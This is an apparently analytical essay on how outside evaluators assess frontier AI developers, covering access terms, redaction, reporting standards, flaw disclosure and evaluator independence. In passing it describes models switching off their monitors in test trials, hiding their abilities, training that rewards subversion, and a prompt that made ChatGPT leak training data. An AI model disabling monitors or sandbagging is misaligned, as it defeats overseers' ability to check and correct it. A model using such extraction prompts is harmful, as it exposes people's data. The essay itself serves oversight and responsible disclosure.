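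OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers all four of the company's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the OpenAI teams whose size is public. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire, along with Apollo's publication terms. The main sources on Anthropic are its own announcements, including *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and press coverage in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The table gives the terms as of early December 2026, and a dash means there is no clear public information.

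| Evaluator and developer | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | — | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on models used only internally |
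| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | METR takes no money from frontier developers | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | — | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | — | METR takes no money from frontier developers | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can redact sensitive information but not veto conclusions |
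| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | — | Some companies cover SecureBio's costs | Under its own principles, a separate report or statement when appropriate |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access for attacks on models, alignment assessments and safeguard tests | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic pays directly | No agreed reporting standard at the announcement |

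Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closest to the September promises. But Anthropic still has the right to redact, and in November it removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly, but that neither exists yet.

The restriction on Transluce's publications is particularly awkward because much of the case for embedding rests on the danger of models that the public cannot use yet. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but can publish results only about released ones. It will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to the committee. The board may therefore learn about a problem with an internal model that Transluce cannot publish.

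Under an unusual rule, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could protect readers from gossip and employees from careless quotation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. The rule is considerably less harmful because Apollo may report any refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

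### Will embedded evaluators become too friendly?

People who share an office with the staff they assess may start to share their assumptions, avoid awkward questions and hope for a job at the company. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim of Columbia University found that bank examiners had become too deferential to the large banks they supervised, some of which had teams of examiners on site.

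AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who can rely on the law. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which Transluce presumably doesn't want to lose. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles ordinary contracting for OpenAI, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

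Distance is only a partial remedy, because an evaluator who works from home can still depend on the developer for future access. An evaluator who never meets the engineers is also less likely to hear about the broken monitor. It is better to keep evaluators close but limit how long each one stays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, and colleagues who never worked on site could review their drafts. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest.

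There is also some early evidence that capture is not inevitable. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns in the field about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. METR was still willing to publish something alarming, but three weeks is too short for friendships and habits to have much effect. What METR publishes after a year or two will be a better test.

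### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection in its title. A developer can show an evaluator thousands of documents without settling whether its model is safe, then advertise the amount of access as if it were a good result. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point about METR's work at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

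This objection is right, but it is a reason to use access better, not to reduce it. In the example of the 10 million sessions, access to the logs became useful only once the evaluator had a specific claim, a monitor and a measured detection rate. An evaluator should settle these before reading the logs, just as it should fix a scoring rule before seeing the scores. Otherwise, it can dismiss each worrying session as a harmless exception.

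Repeatability is harder, because outsiders will never be able to rerun most embedded work, but a second embedded organisation could repeat part of it. If METR and Apollo independently searched the same OpenAI training records and reached different conclusions, readers would learn more from the two reports together than from either alone. The Forum's second condition would allow evaluators to publish such disagreements.

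### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz thinks it does not, though he welcomes the pilot and calls all four assessors good choices. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. Transluce agrees on the main point, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

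Von Arx, one of the critics who spoke to NPR, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly, especially after the dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

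OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but they do not explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there were no standards either.

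Limited access can still produce valuable findings if the evaluator limits its claims to what it examined. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A serious failure there would matter even if METR learned nothing about OpenAI's other models, but if METR found no failures, it could conclude little about those other models.

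*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Apollo considered the terms of its pilot with OpenAI too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo can report whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but should draw no conclusion about OpenAI's training as a whole.

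## What must an evaluator report, and what may be withheld?

An evaluator has to report the scope, methods and terms of its work alongside the result, because outsiders have no other way to find out about them. For example, readers will learn how narrow Apollo's work at OpenAI was only if Apollo says so in its reports.

### What a reader needs to judge a result

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model scored 75% on a virology test. That score is hard to interpret on its own. The table uses invented entries to show what the evaluator would need to add.

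| Item | Example entry | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The developer's July checkpoint, with safety filters off | Assuming the result applies to the released product |
| Access and time | Nine working days, without the model's visible reasoning | Assuming the evaluator could have spotted deliberate underperformance |
| Methods and settings | One attempt per question; prompts and grading rules in an appendix | Comparing it with a score that allowed five attempts |
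| Raw scores and uncertainty | 150 of 200 correct; 95% interval 69–81% | Treating a three-point lead over another model as real |
| Failed and discarded runs | Two runs discarded after a server fault, with their scores | Missing that the discarded runs would have changed the average |
| Payment | The developer covered computing costs and paid nothing else | Missing a financial tie, or imagining one |
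| Review of the text | The developer saw a draft and asked for six changes; the evaluator made four | Taking the developer's wording for the evaluator's |
| What the result does not show | Whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory | Reading a quiz score as a measure of danger |

Evaluators can easily leave out failed runs because they usually have a good excuse. A server fault, for example, is a sound reason to discard a run. But if an evaluator discards three runs out of ten, and all three had low scores, the average goes up. If the evaluator lists the discarded scores in an appendix, readers can calculate the average with and without them.

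Some of these entries need only a sentence. In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Readers therefore knew not to treat it as an inspection of the company.

Evaluators should also separate the evidence readers can check from the evidence they can't. METR (2026) listed the two kinds under separate headings in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public evidence included the system card and METR's own measurements of the model, while the non-public evidence came from Anthropic. A sceptical reader could then judge how much of the argument the public evidence supported by itself.

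### Reporting templates

A template helps evaluators remember what to include and makes omissions easier to see. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is meant for the reports that developers publish with their models, though outside evaluators could use it too.

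A report that follows STREAM should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and graded it, and how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the model's abilities. It should also give the model's results and people's results on the same test, and explain how the developer interpreted the scores. The comparison with people is particularly useful in biology. A model's score of 40% might worry a reader if expert virologists averaged 25%, but reassure them if students averaged 70%. The standard comes with a three-page form and examples of good answers.

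In *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that evaluators have rarely adopted templates that they must fill in by hand. Their system collects published results and fills in most of each evaluation card automatically. To decide what a card should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

Each card traces a score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection that combines several of them, the individual benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader might see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH. The card shows that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. The card also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores reported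 only by the developer, and results that are hard to compare.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and found large gaps:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.
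- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards call for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last figure comes from a small group of results that may be unusual, because people may be more likely to repeat a test whose result they doubt. Some settings may also be in PDFs that were never added to the databases the system uses, but a customer comparing two models would have the same trouble finding them.

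A third template, Audit Cards, by Staufer, Yang, Reuel and colleagues (2025), focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. The three templates complement each other fairly well.

| Template | Main subject | Who fills it in | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports | The developer | Other kinds of danger |
| Audit Cards | Who evaluated the system, with what access, and who checked the work | The evaluator | Detailed results |
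| Evaluation Cards | Benchmark scores from many sources | Mostly software | Decisions that nobody published |

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left the gap in the third row. They omitted pilot runs and commitments made before a test because software cannot collect what evaluators haven't published. An evaluator testing a model's knowledge of virology could therefore use STREAM to describe the test, use Audit Cards to describe the terms, and report the scores in a format that Evaluation Cards can read. If answering a question would reveal a secret, the evaluator should write "withheld" and give the reason, because a blank could also mean that nobody did the work.

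### Good and bad reasons to withhold something

The clearest reason to withhold details is that they could help someone cause harm. An evaluator can report that a model gave accurate help with 12 of 40 steps in growing a dangerous virus without printing the steps. It can also name the kind of trick that got past the safeguards without including the prompt. Outsiders can't repeat the test without these details, so a second specialist with permission to see them should repeat it.

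Evaluators must also remove personal data from what they publish. The logs of a company's internal AI use may contain employees' names, and customers' logs may include questions about their health. A summary or a reworded example is usually enough in place of the original text. Evaluators may also need to hide the identities of people they interview, since in a team of four, even a job title could reveal who criticised the head of safety.

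Trade secrets are harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell how valuable they are. Anthropic cites information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. An evaluator can often publish a ratio instead of the underlying amounts. For example, reporting that a company used three times as much computing as last year shows a trend without revealing how many chips the company has.

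Evaluators have their own reason to withhold test questions, since developers could train on them. They can publish a few retired questions as examples, along with a cryptographic hash of the full set, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a developer later disputes the result, the evaluator can show the questions to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

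None of these reasons justifies hiding a bad result, but bad results and secrets often appear in the same sentence. For example, an evaluator might write that a model switched off its monitor in 14 of 200 trials after a new kind of training. The developer can fairly ask the evaluator to remove the description of the training, but removing the 14 trials as well would hide the finding. A useful test is whether the developer would have wanted the same cut if the model had left the monitor on in all 200 trials.

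### Limits on redaction

Outsiders can rarely judge what an evaluator must report and what may be withheld, so the evaluator and developer should agree on limits before the work starts. The developer should give a specific reason for each cut, such as "this reveals how the company generates its training data." The evaluator can challenge a reason like that, perhaps by offering a less detailed sentence. "Confidential" is too vague a reason because it describes nearly everything inside a company.

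Most redactions should also have an end date. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for time limits but did not set any. A sensible contract might protect details of an unreleased model until its release, a weakness in the safeguards until the developer fixes it, and a training method for a year or two. Personal data and instructions for growing a virus would stay redacted permanently.

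The evaluator also needs the right to tell readers that the developer cut something and whether the cut mattered. This right is central to the transparency policy METR published in October 2026. It prevents a developer from quietly removing the finding on which a conclusion depends, although readers still can't see the missing evidence.

When redactions are unimportant, the evaluator's statement about them can be very short. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. In one sentence at the top of the public version, METR stated that it considered none of the redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

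A company can also leave evidence out of its report instead of redacting it. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An evaluator who has time should compare what the company knew with what it published.

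### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

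METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass a set of tests, and may not apply to work without clear answers. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR gave several figures for the acceleration:

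| Basis | Estimated speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers random variation under one method of analysis but not the possibility that METR chose the wrong method, so publishing only the first row would have made the result look more certain than it was. METR suggested that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

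METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also gave reasons the estimate could be wrong, including that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

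News reports sometimes drop careful wording. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the uncertainty and the limit to well-specified tasks. An evaluator can't prevent this, but it can put the main limit in the same sentence as the number, so that a journalist would have to remove it deliberately.

### What Anthropic cut

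Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the secrets behind them.

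The cuts affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can form their own view of the 1.9 from the public benchmark scores. They have much less basis for judging METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That finding is probably the more important one for anyone deciding how quickly to prepare.

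Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the public report as the part of the argument METR was allowed to make, and thinks METR is implying that the full argument is stronger. That may be true, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so readers should not assume that it all supports the same conclusion.

Anthropic's reason for the cuts is that the information could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, and it is about safety as well as profit, since Anthropic has called for slower AI development. But it is also extremely broad, because nearly every informative fact in a study of what makes AI research faster could help another company speed up its own research. A rule that permits each cut for this reason can therefore leave the public with very little information.

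Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to rely on private judgement. Accountants have accepted methods, so readers can understand what an auditor did without seeing the company's books, but AI evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't criticise the methods, and the field will take longer to develop good ones.

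Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. Both positions are reasonable, because the public needs enough evidence to improve the methods, and a government body could check the evidence that has to stay secret. An official could use METR's table to request specific documents for that check.

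As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR told readers about this, but a right to disclose redactions would not have covered it, because METR had no finding for Anthropic to redact. Evaluators should list the work they planned but did not do, and say who decided against it.

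METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published a shorter review on the same day, comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this in August as the company's belief, along with the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products.

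The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one important measure. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

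Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but the difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework also uses a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a threshold in the framework depends on whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether the increase plausibly comes from AI. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a company that is still below the threshold, while "roughly two" suggests one that may already have crossed it.

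The public wording also left out Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high, which would have supported its case, so the company may just have been shortening a complicated passage. METR found the problem because it could read both versions, and nobody could have found it by testing Claude.

Other people could also use the published part of METR's work. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

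### Why editing is worse than redaction

In September 2026, METR produced a summary on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under terms that let Anthropic edit the text. Edits are harder for readers to notice than redactions, which the evaluator can point out. An edited passage looks complete and appears under the evaluator's name, so readers cannot know who chose the words.

A small edit can make a result sound better. "We could not rule out that the model hid its abilities" and "We found no evidence that the model hid its abilities" could describe the same test, but only the second sounds like good news. Anthropic's right to edit means that readers have to consider whether each sentence was softened, though it does not prove that any were.

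METR's terms with Anthropic changed twice in the following weeks. The October terms gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use, and the November terms replaced the veto with a narrower right to redact. Anthropic removed far more in November than in October, but the November terms were better for readers because they learned of the cuts. Even an unused veto could influence what an evaluator dares to write in later reports.

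Developers should still see drafts, because they can catch factual mistakes and accidental disclosures. They can send comments, and the evaluator can decide which to accept. If a developer insists on editing the text, the two organisations should publish it as a joint statement, or the developer should publish it under its own name.

### How to report a newly found flaw

Evaluators sometimes find a problem that can't wait for their final report, such as a phrase that makes a chatbot reveal other customers' data. Software security researchers have dealt with similar discoveries for decades. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI researchers and companies adapt the methods used in software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on much more than security, and a shared centre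 that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects.

The evaluator should normally tell the developer first, because the developer is usually the one that can fix the problem. A good report gives the exact version of the system, the time of the test, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and the policy or expectation that the behaviour violates. Many AI flaws appear only some of the time, so the report should also include how often the flaw appeared. For example, "The chatbot revealed another customer's address in 6 of 500 conversations" gives the developer a baseline for testing its repair.

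If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, the evaluator may need to report a problem to both companies. The bank can switch off the chatbot right away, but only the model's developer can retrain the model.

The evaluator also has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Security researchers have no single rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives companies 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle reports of flaws, normally publishes after 45 days. A deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason not to put it off indefinitely.

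Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) followed the 90-day rule in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. On 11 July 2023, they found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published at the end of November. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied.

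A fixed deadline works less well for some AI flaws. A developer may block one phrase in a day but need months to remove the underlying behaviour by retraining the model. Some information, such as a reliable way to get instructions for a weapon, may remain dangerous after the repair because it also works on older models that anyone can download. In such cases the evaluator can report on time that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but withhold the method. Project Zero now does something similar with ordinary software. It announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, but gives no technical details.

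Evaluators should also tell other developers early if the flaw affects their systems. Longpre and colleagues emphasise that many AI flaws transfer between systems, so a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat its competitors'. An evaluator who tells only one company leaves the others' users exposed. But each additional recipient could leak the method, so it makes sense to try the prompt on other public models first, if their terms allow it, and send details only to the companies whose models it works on.

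The table gives a reasonable starting point for four common situations.

| Flaw | Tell first | Tell other developers | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents refund rules | The company that runs it, and the model's developer if the model is the cause | Not usually necessary | After the repair, or after 90 days |
| A prompt defeats several companies' safeguards | Every affected developer, on the same day | Already informed | After the repairs, or after 90 days, without the prompt if it still works |
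| A model gives reliable help with a biological weapon | The developer and a government institute | As soon as the evaluator confirms that their models are affected, through a secure channel | The existence of the flaw, but probably never the method |
| Attackers are already using a flaw | The developer | Immediately, if it affects them | A warning to users within about a week |

These times apply to people who are free to publish. An evaluator under contract should settle the times before testing, and also decide which government contact to tell about an urgent danger. Uninvited researchers also have to consider whether the developer could sue them or close their accounts.

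If the developer doesn't reply, the evaluator can try a second contact and then ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center for help. A shared AI centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues propose would be more useful, because it could find out which other products use the same model. An outside researcher usually can't do this, because a bank, for example, may not say whose model its chatbot uses and may change supplier without telling anyone.

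When the developer announces a repair, the evaluator should repeat the original test and several variations. Suppose the chatbot no longer reveals addresses in response to the reported phrase, but still does so in 5 of 500 conversations that use the phrase in French. The repair has blocked the reported phrase without fixing the underlying flaw. The evaluator should tell the developer this before publishing, and the published report should give the results for both languages.

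## When does an evaluator count as independent?

Readers of even a careful report rely on the evaluator's judgement for some of its conclusions, so they need to know who might have influenced that judgement. This concern had become public by the autumn of 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that many questions about the field's independence were open. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

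According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, independent evaluators must be free of undue influence from the developer and from anyone who supplies resources for a test. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. A university team might be free to publish anything it likes, for example, but lose access to the model after a month and be unable to repeat its tests.

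On this definition, independence comes in degrees, and an evaluator can be independent of one company but not of its competitor. Readers can judge independence more easily by looking at the evaluator's ties one at a time.

### Five ties that readers can check

| Tie | What to check | How it can bias an honest evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Who owns the evaluator, sits on its board or can replace its director | The director avoids projects that would upset the owner |
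| Income | Who pays, how much, and what the evaluator gets free | The evaluator stops looking once it has a result the client will accept |
| Staff | Past, present and possible future jobs, shares, and relatives' interests | A former colleague's explanation sounds more convincing than a stranger's |
| Method and text | Who chose the tests, set the scoring rules and could change the report | The evaluator tests only what the developer suggested |
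| Future access | Whether the evaluator needs the same company's cooperation again | The evaluator chooses the milder wording when either would be accurate |

These effects can occur without anyone lying. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 trials to find out whether a model disables the software that monitors it. The model clearly does so in 10 trials and clearly doesn't in 160, but the other 30 transcripts are hard to interpret. The failure rate is 10% if the evaluator counts a third of the unclear trials as failures, and 15% if they count two thirds. Both counts could be defensible, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer might reach the lower one without noticing any bias.

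Medical research provides some evidence that this kind of influence is real. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies funded by drug and device makers were about 1.3 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable conclusions. The industry-funded studies were not noticeably worse on standard safeguards such as random allocation, so the difference may come from choices those safeguards don't cover, such as which treatment to compare a new drug with. AI evaluators make many similar choices and have fewer standard safeguards.

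Owners can influence an evaluator without changing its reports. A developer that owned 40% of an evaluator could help choose the director, who would decide whether to spend the next year on routine chatbot tests or on a difficult investigation of the developer's monitoring. If the director chose the routine tests, every published result might be accurate, but nobody outside the evaluator would know that it had decided against the investigation.

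The form of an evaluator's income matters as well as the amount. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control if the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period, but free computing credits as only partly so, because the company can stop supplying them. METR says that donations fund its work, but that developers have also given it access and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens can also affect the method, because an evaluator that uses a company's free model to sort transcripts from that model may miss errors it tends to make both in producing transcripts and in sorting them.

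Former employees can be biased in either direction. Someone who spent three years at a developer may accept a weak safeguard because "we always did it that way", while someone who left after an argument may assume the worst. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer has a simpler conflict, because they lose money if a harsh report lowers the share price.

The University of Massachusetts's medical school has rules that let the people who assess AI systems control their own methods and reports. According to its page *Independence and safeguards*, the assessors fix the clinical scenarios, expected answers and scoring criteria before they see a system's output. The company whose system is being assessed explains its intended use, provides access and corrects factual errors, but does not control the ratings or conclusions.

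An evaluator can write the questions and still lack this control. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing and analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and two of the projects did not run any models.

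An evaluator's dependence on developers for future access is the hardest tie to remove. When METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, it said it tentatively planned a similar exercise in late 2026, which would again need developers to take part. This is an ordinary plan, but it gives METR a reason to keep those developers happy. An evaluator can disclose such a reason but will still have it when writing the next report.

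### What AEF-1 forbids, and what evaluators only have to disclose

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, endorsed the key provisions of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The Commission has also published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

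AEF-1 covers control in section 2.2 and conflicts of interest in section 2.4, and Bak-Coleman quotes the main wording of both. Section 2.2 sets this condition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose system the evaluator is testing. A developer that can appoint most of an evaluator's board clearly has organisational control. Financial control is harder to judge. A developer that provides 5% of the evaluator's budget probably doesn't have it, but one that provides 60% might.

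Section 2.4 requires only that an evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", however serious those conflicts are. More specific questions then cover whether a competitor owns shares in the evaluator and whether its staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors.

The table applies this wording to several situations.

| Situation | Result under AEF-1 |
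|---|---|
| The tested developer controls the evaluator | Section 2.2 forbids it |
| A competitor controls the evaluator | Section 2.2 does not forbid it, but the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor holds |
| A competitor owns a small stake in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it |
| A staff member also works for the developer | The evaluator must disclose it |
| A staff member left the developer last month | No specific question |
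| A staff member has a job offer from the developer | No specific question |
| A staff member's sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question |
| A donor owns shares in the developer | No specific question |

The last four situations may still fall under the general duty in section 2.4. For example, a job offer from the company under evaluation is a potential conflict, and an evaluator who hid such an offer would arguably breach the standard even if it answered every specific question truthfully. But a busy evaluator will probably answer only the specific questions, and readers of those answers won't know about the offer.

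The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is stricter about evaluators who work inside developers, because it rules out some business ties and calls for evaluators to mitigate other conflicts as well as disclose them. The letter doesn't explain how to mitigate a conflict or when one is too serious for the work to go ahead.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in blog posts on 28 November and 3 December 2026. In the first, Bak-Coleman wrote that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to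 Transluce, which chairs the Forum.

Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if oil companies' investors had paid for the organisations that check oil companies. The comparison is fair about public trust, but it is less clear which way the money would push an AI evaluator. A donor who owns AI shares might prefer reassuring findings, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous might prefer alarming ones, and the same donor could have both motives.

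Bak-Coleman also has a strong view of the subject and dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim. Many of the evaluators under discussion take that danger seriously. But whatever readers think about the danger, they can assess the December criticisms by checking AEF-1's wording for gaps.

The December post starts with an invented case. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers the founder a well-paid job there. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if he wrote a harsh report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

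The wording supports the complaint about past and future jobs, because "simultaneously" excludes both. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past work. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credited him in its *Frontier Risk Report* but did not mention his previous job in its completed checklist. Both describe the earlier work on their own websites, so neither was hiding it, and there is no evidence that it affected the results. Still, readers should not have to search personal websites to learn about it.

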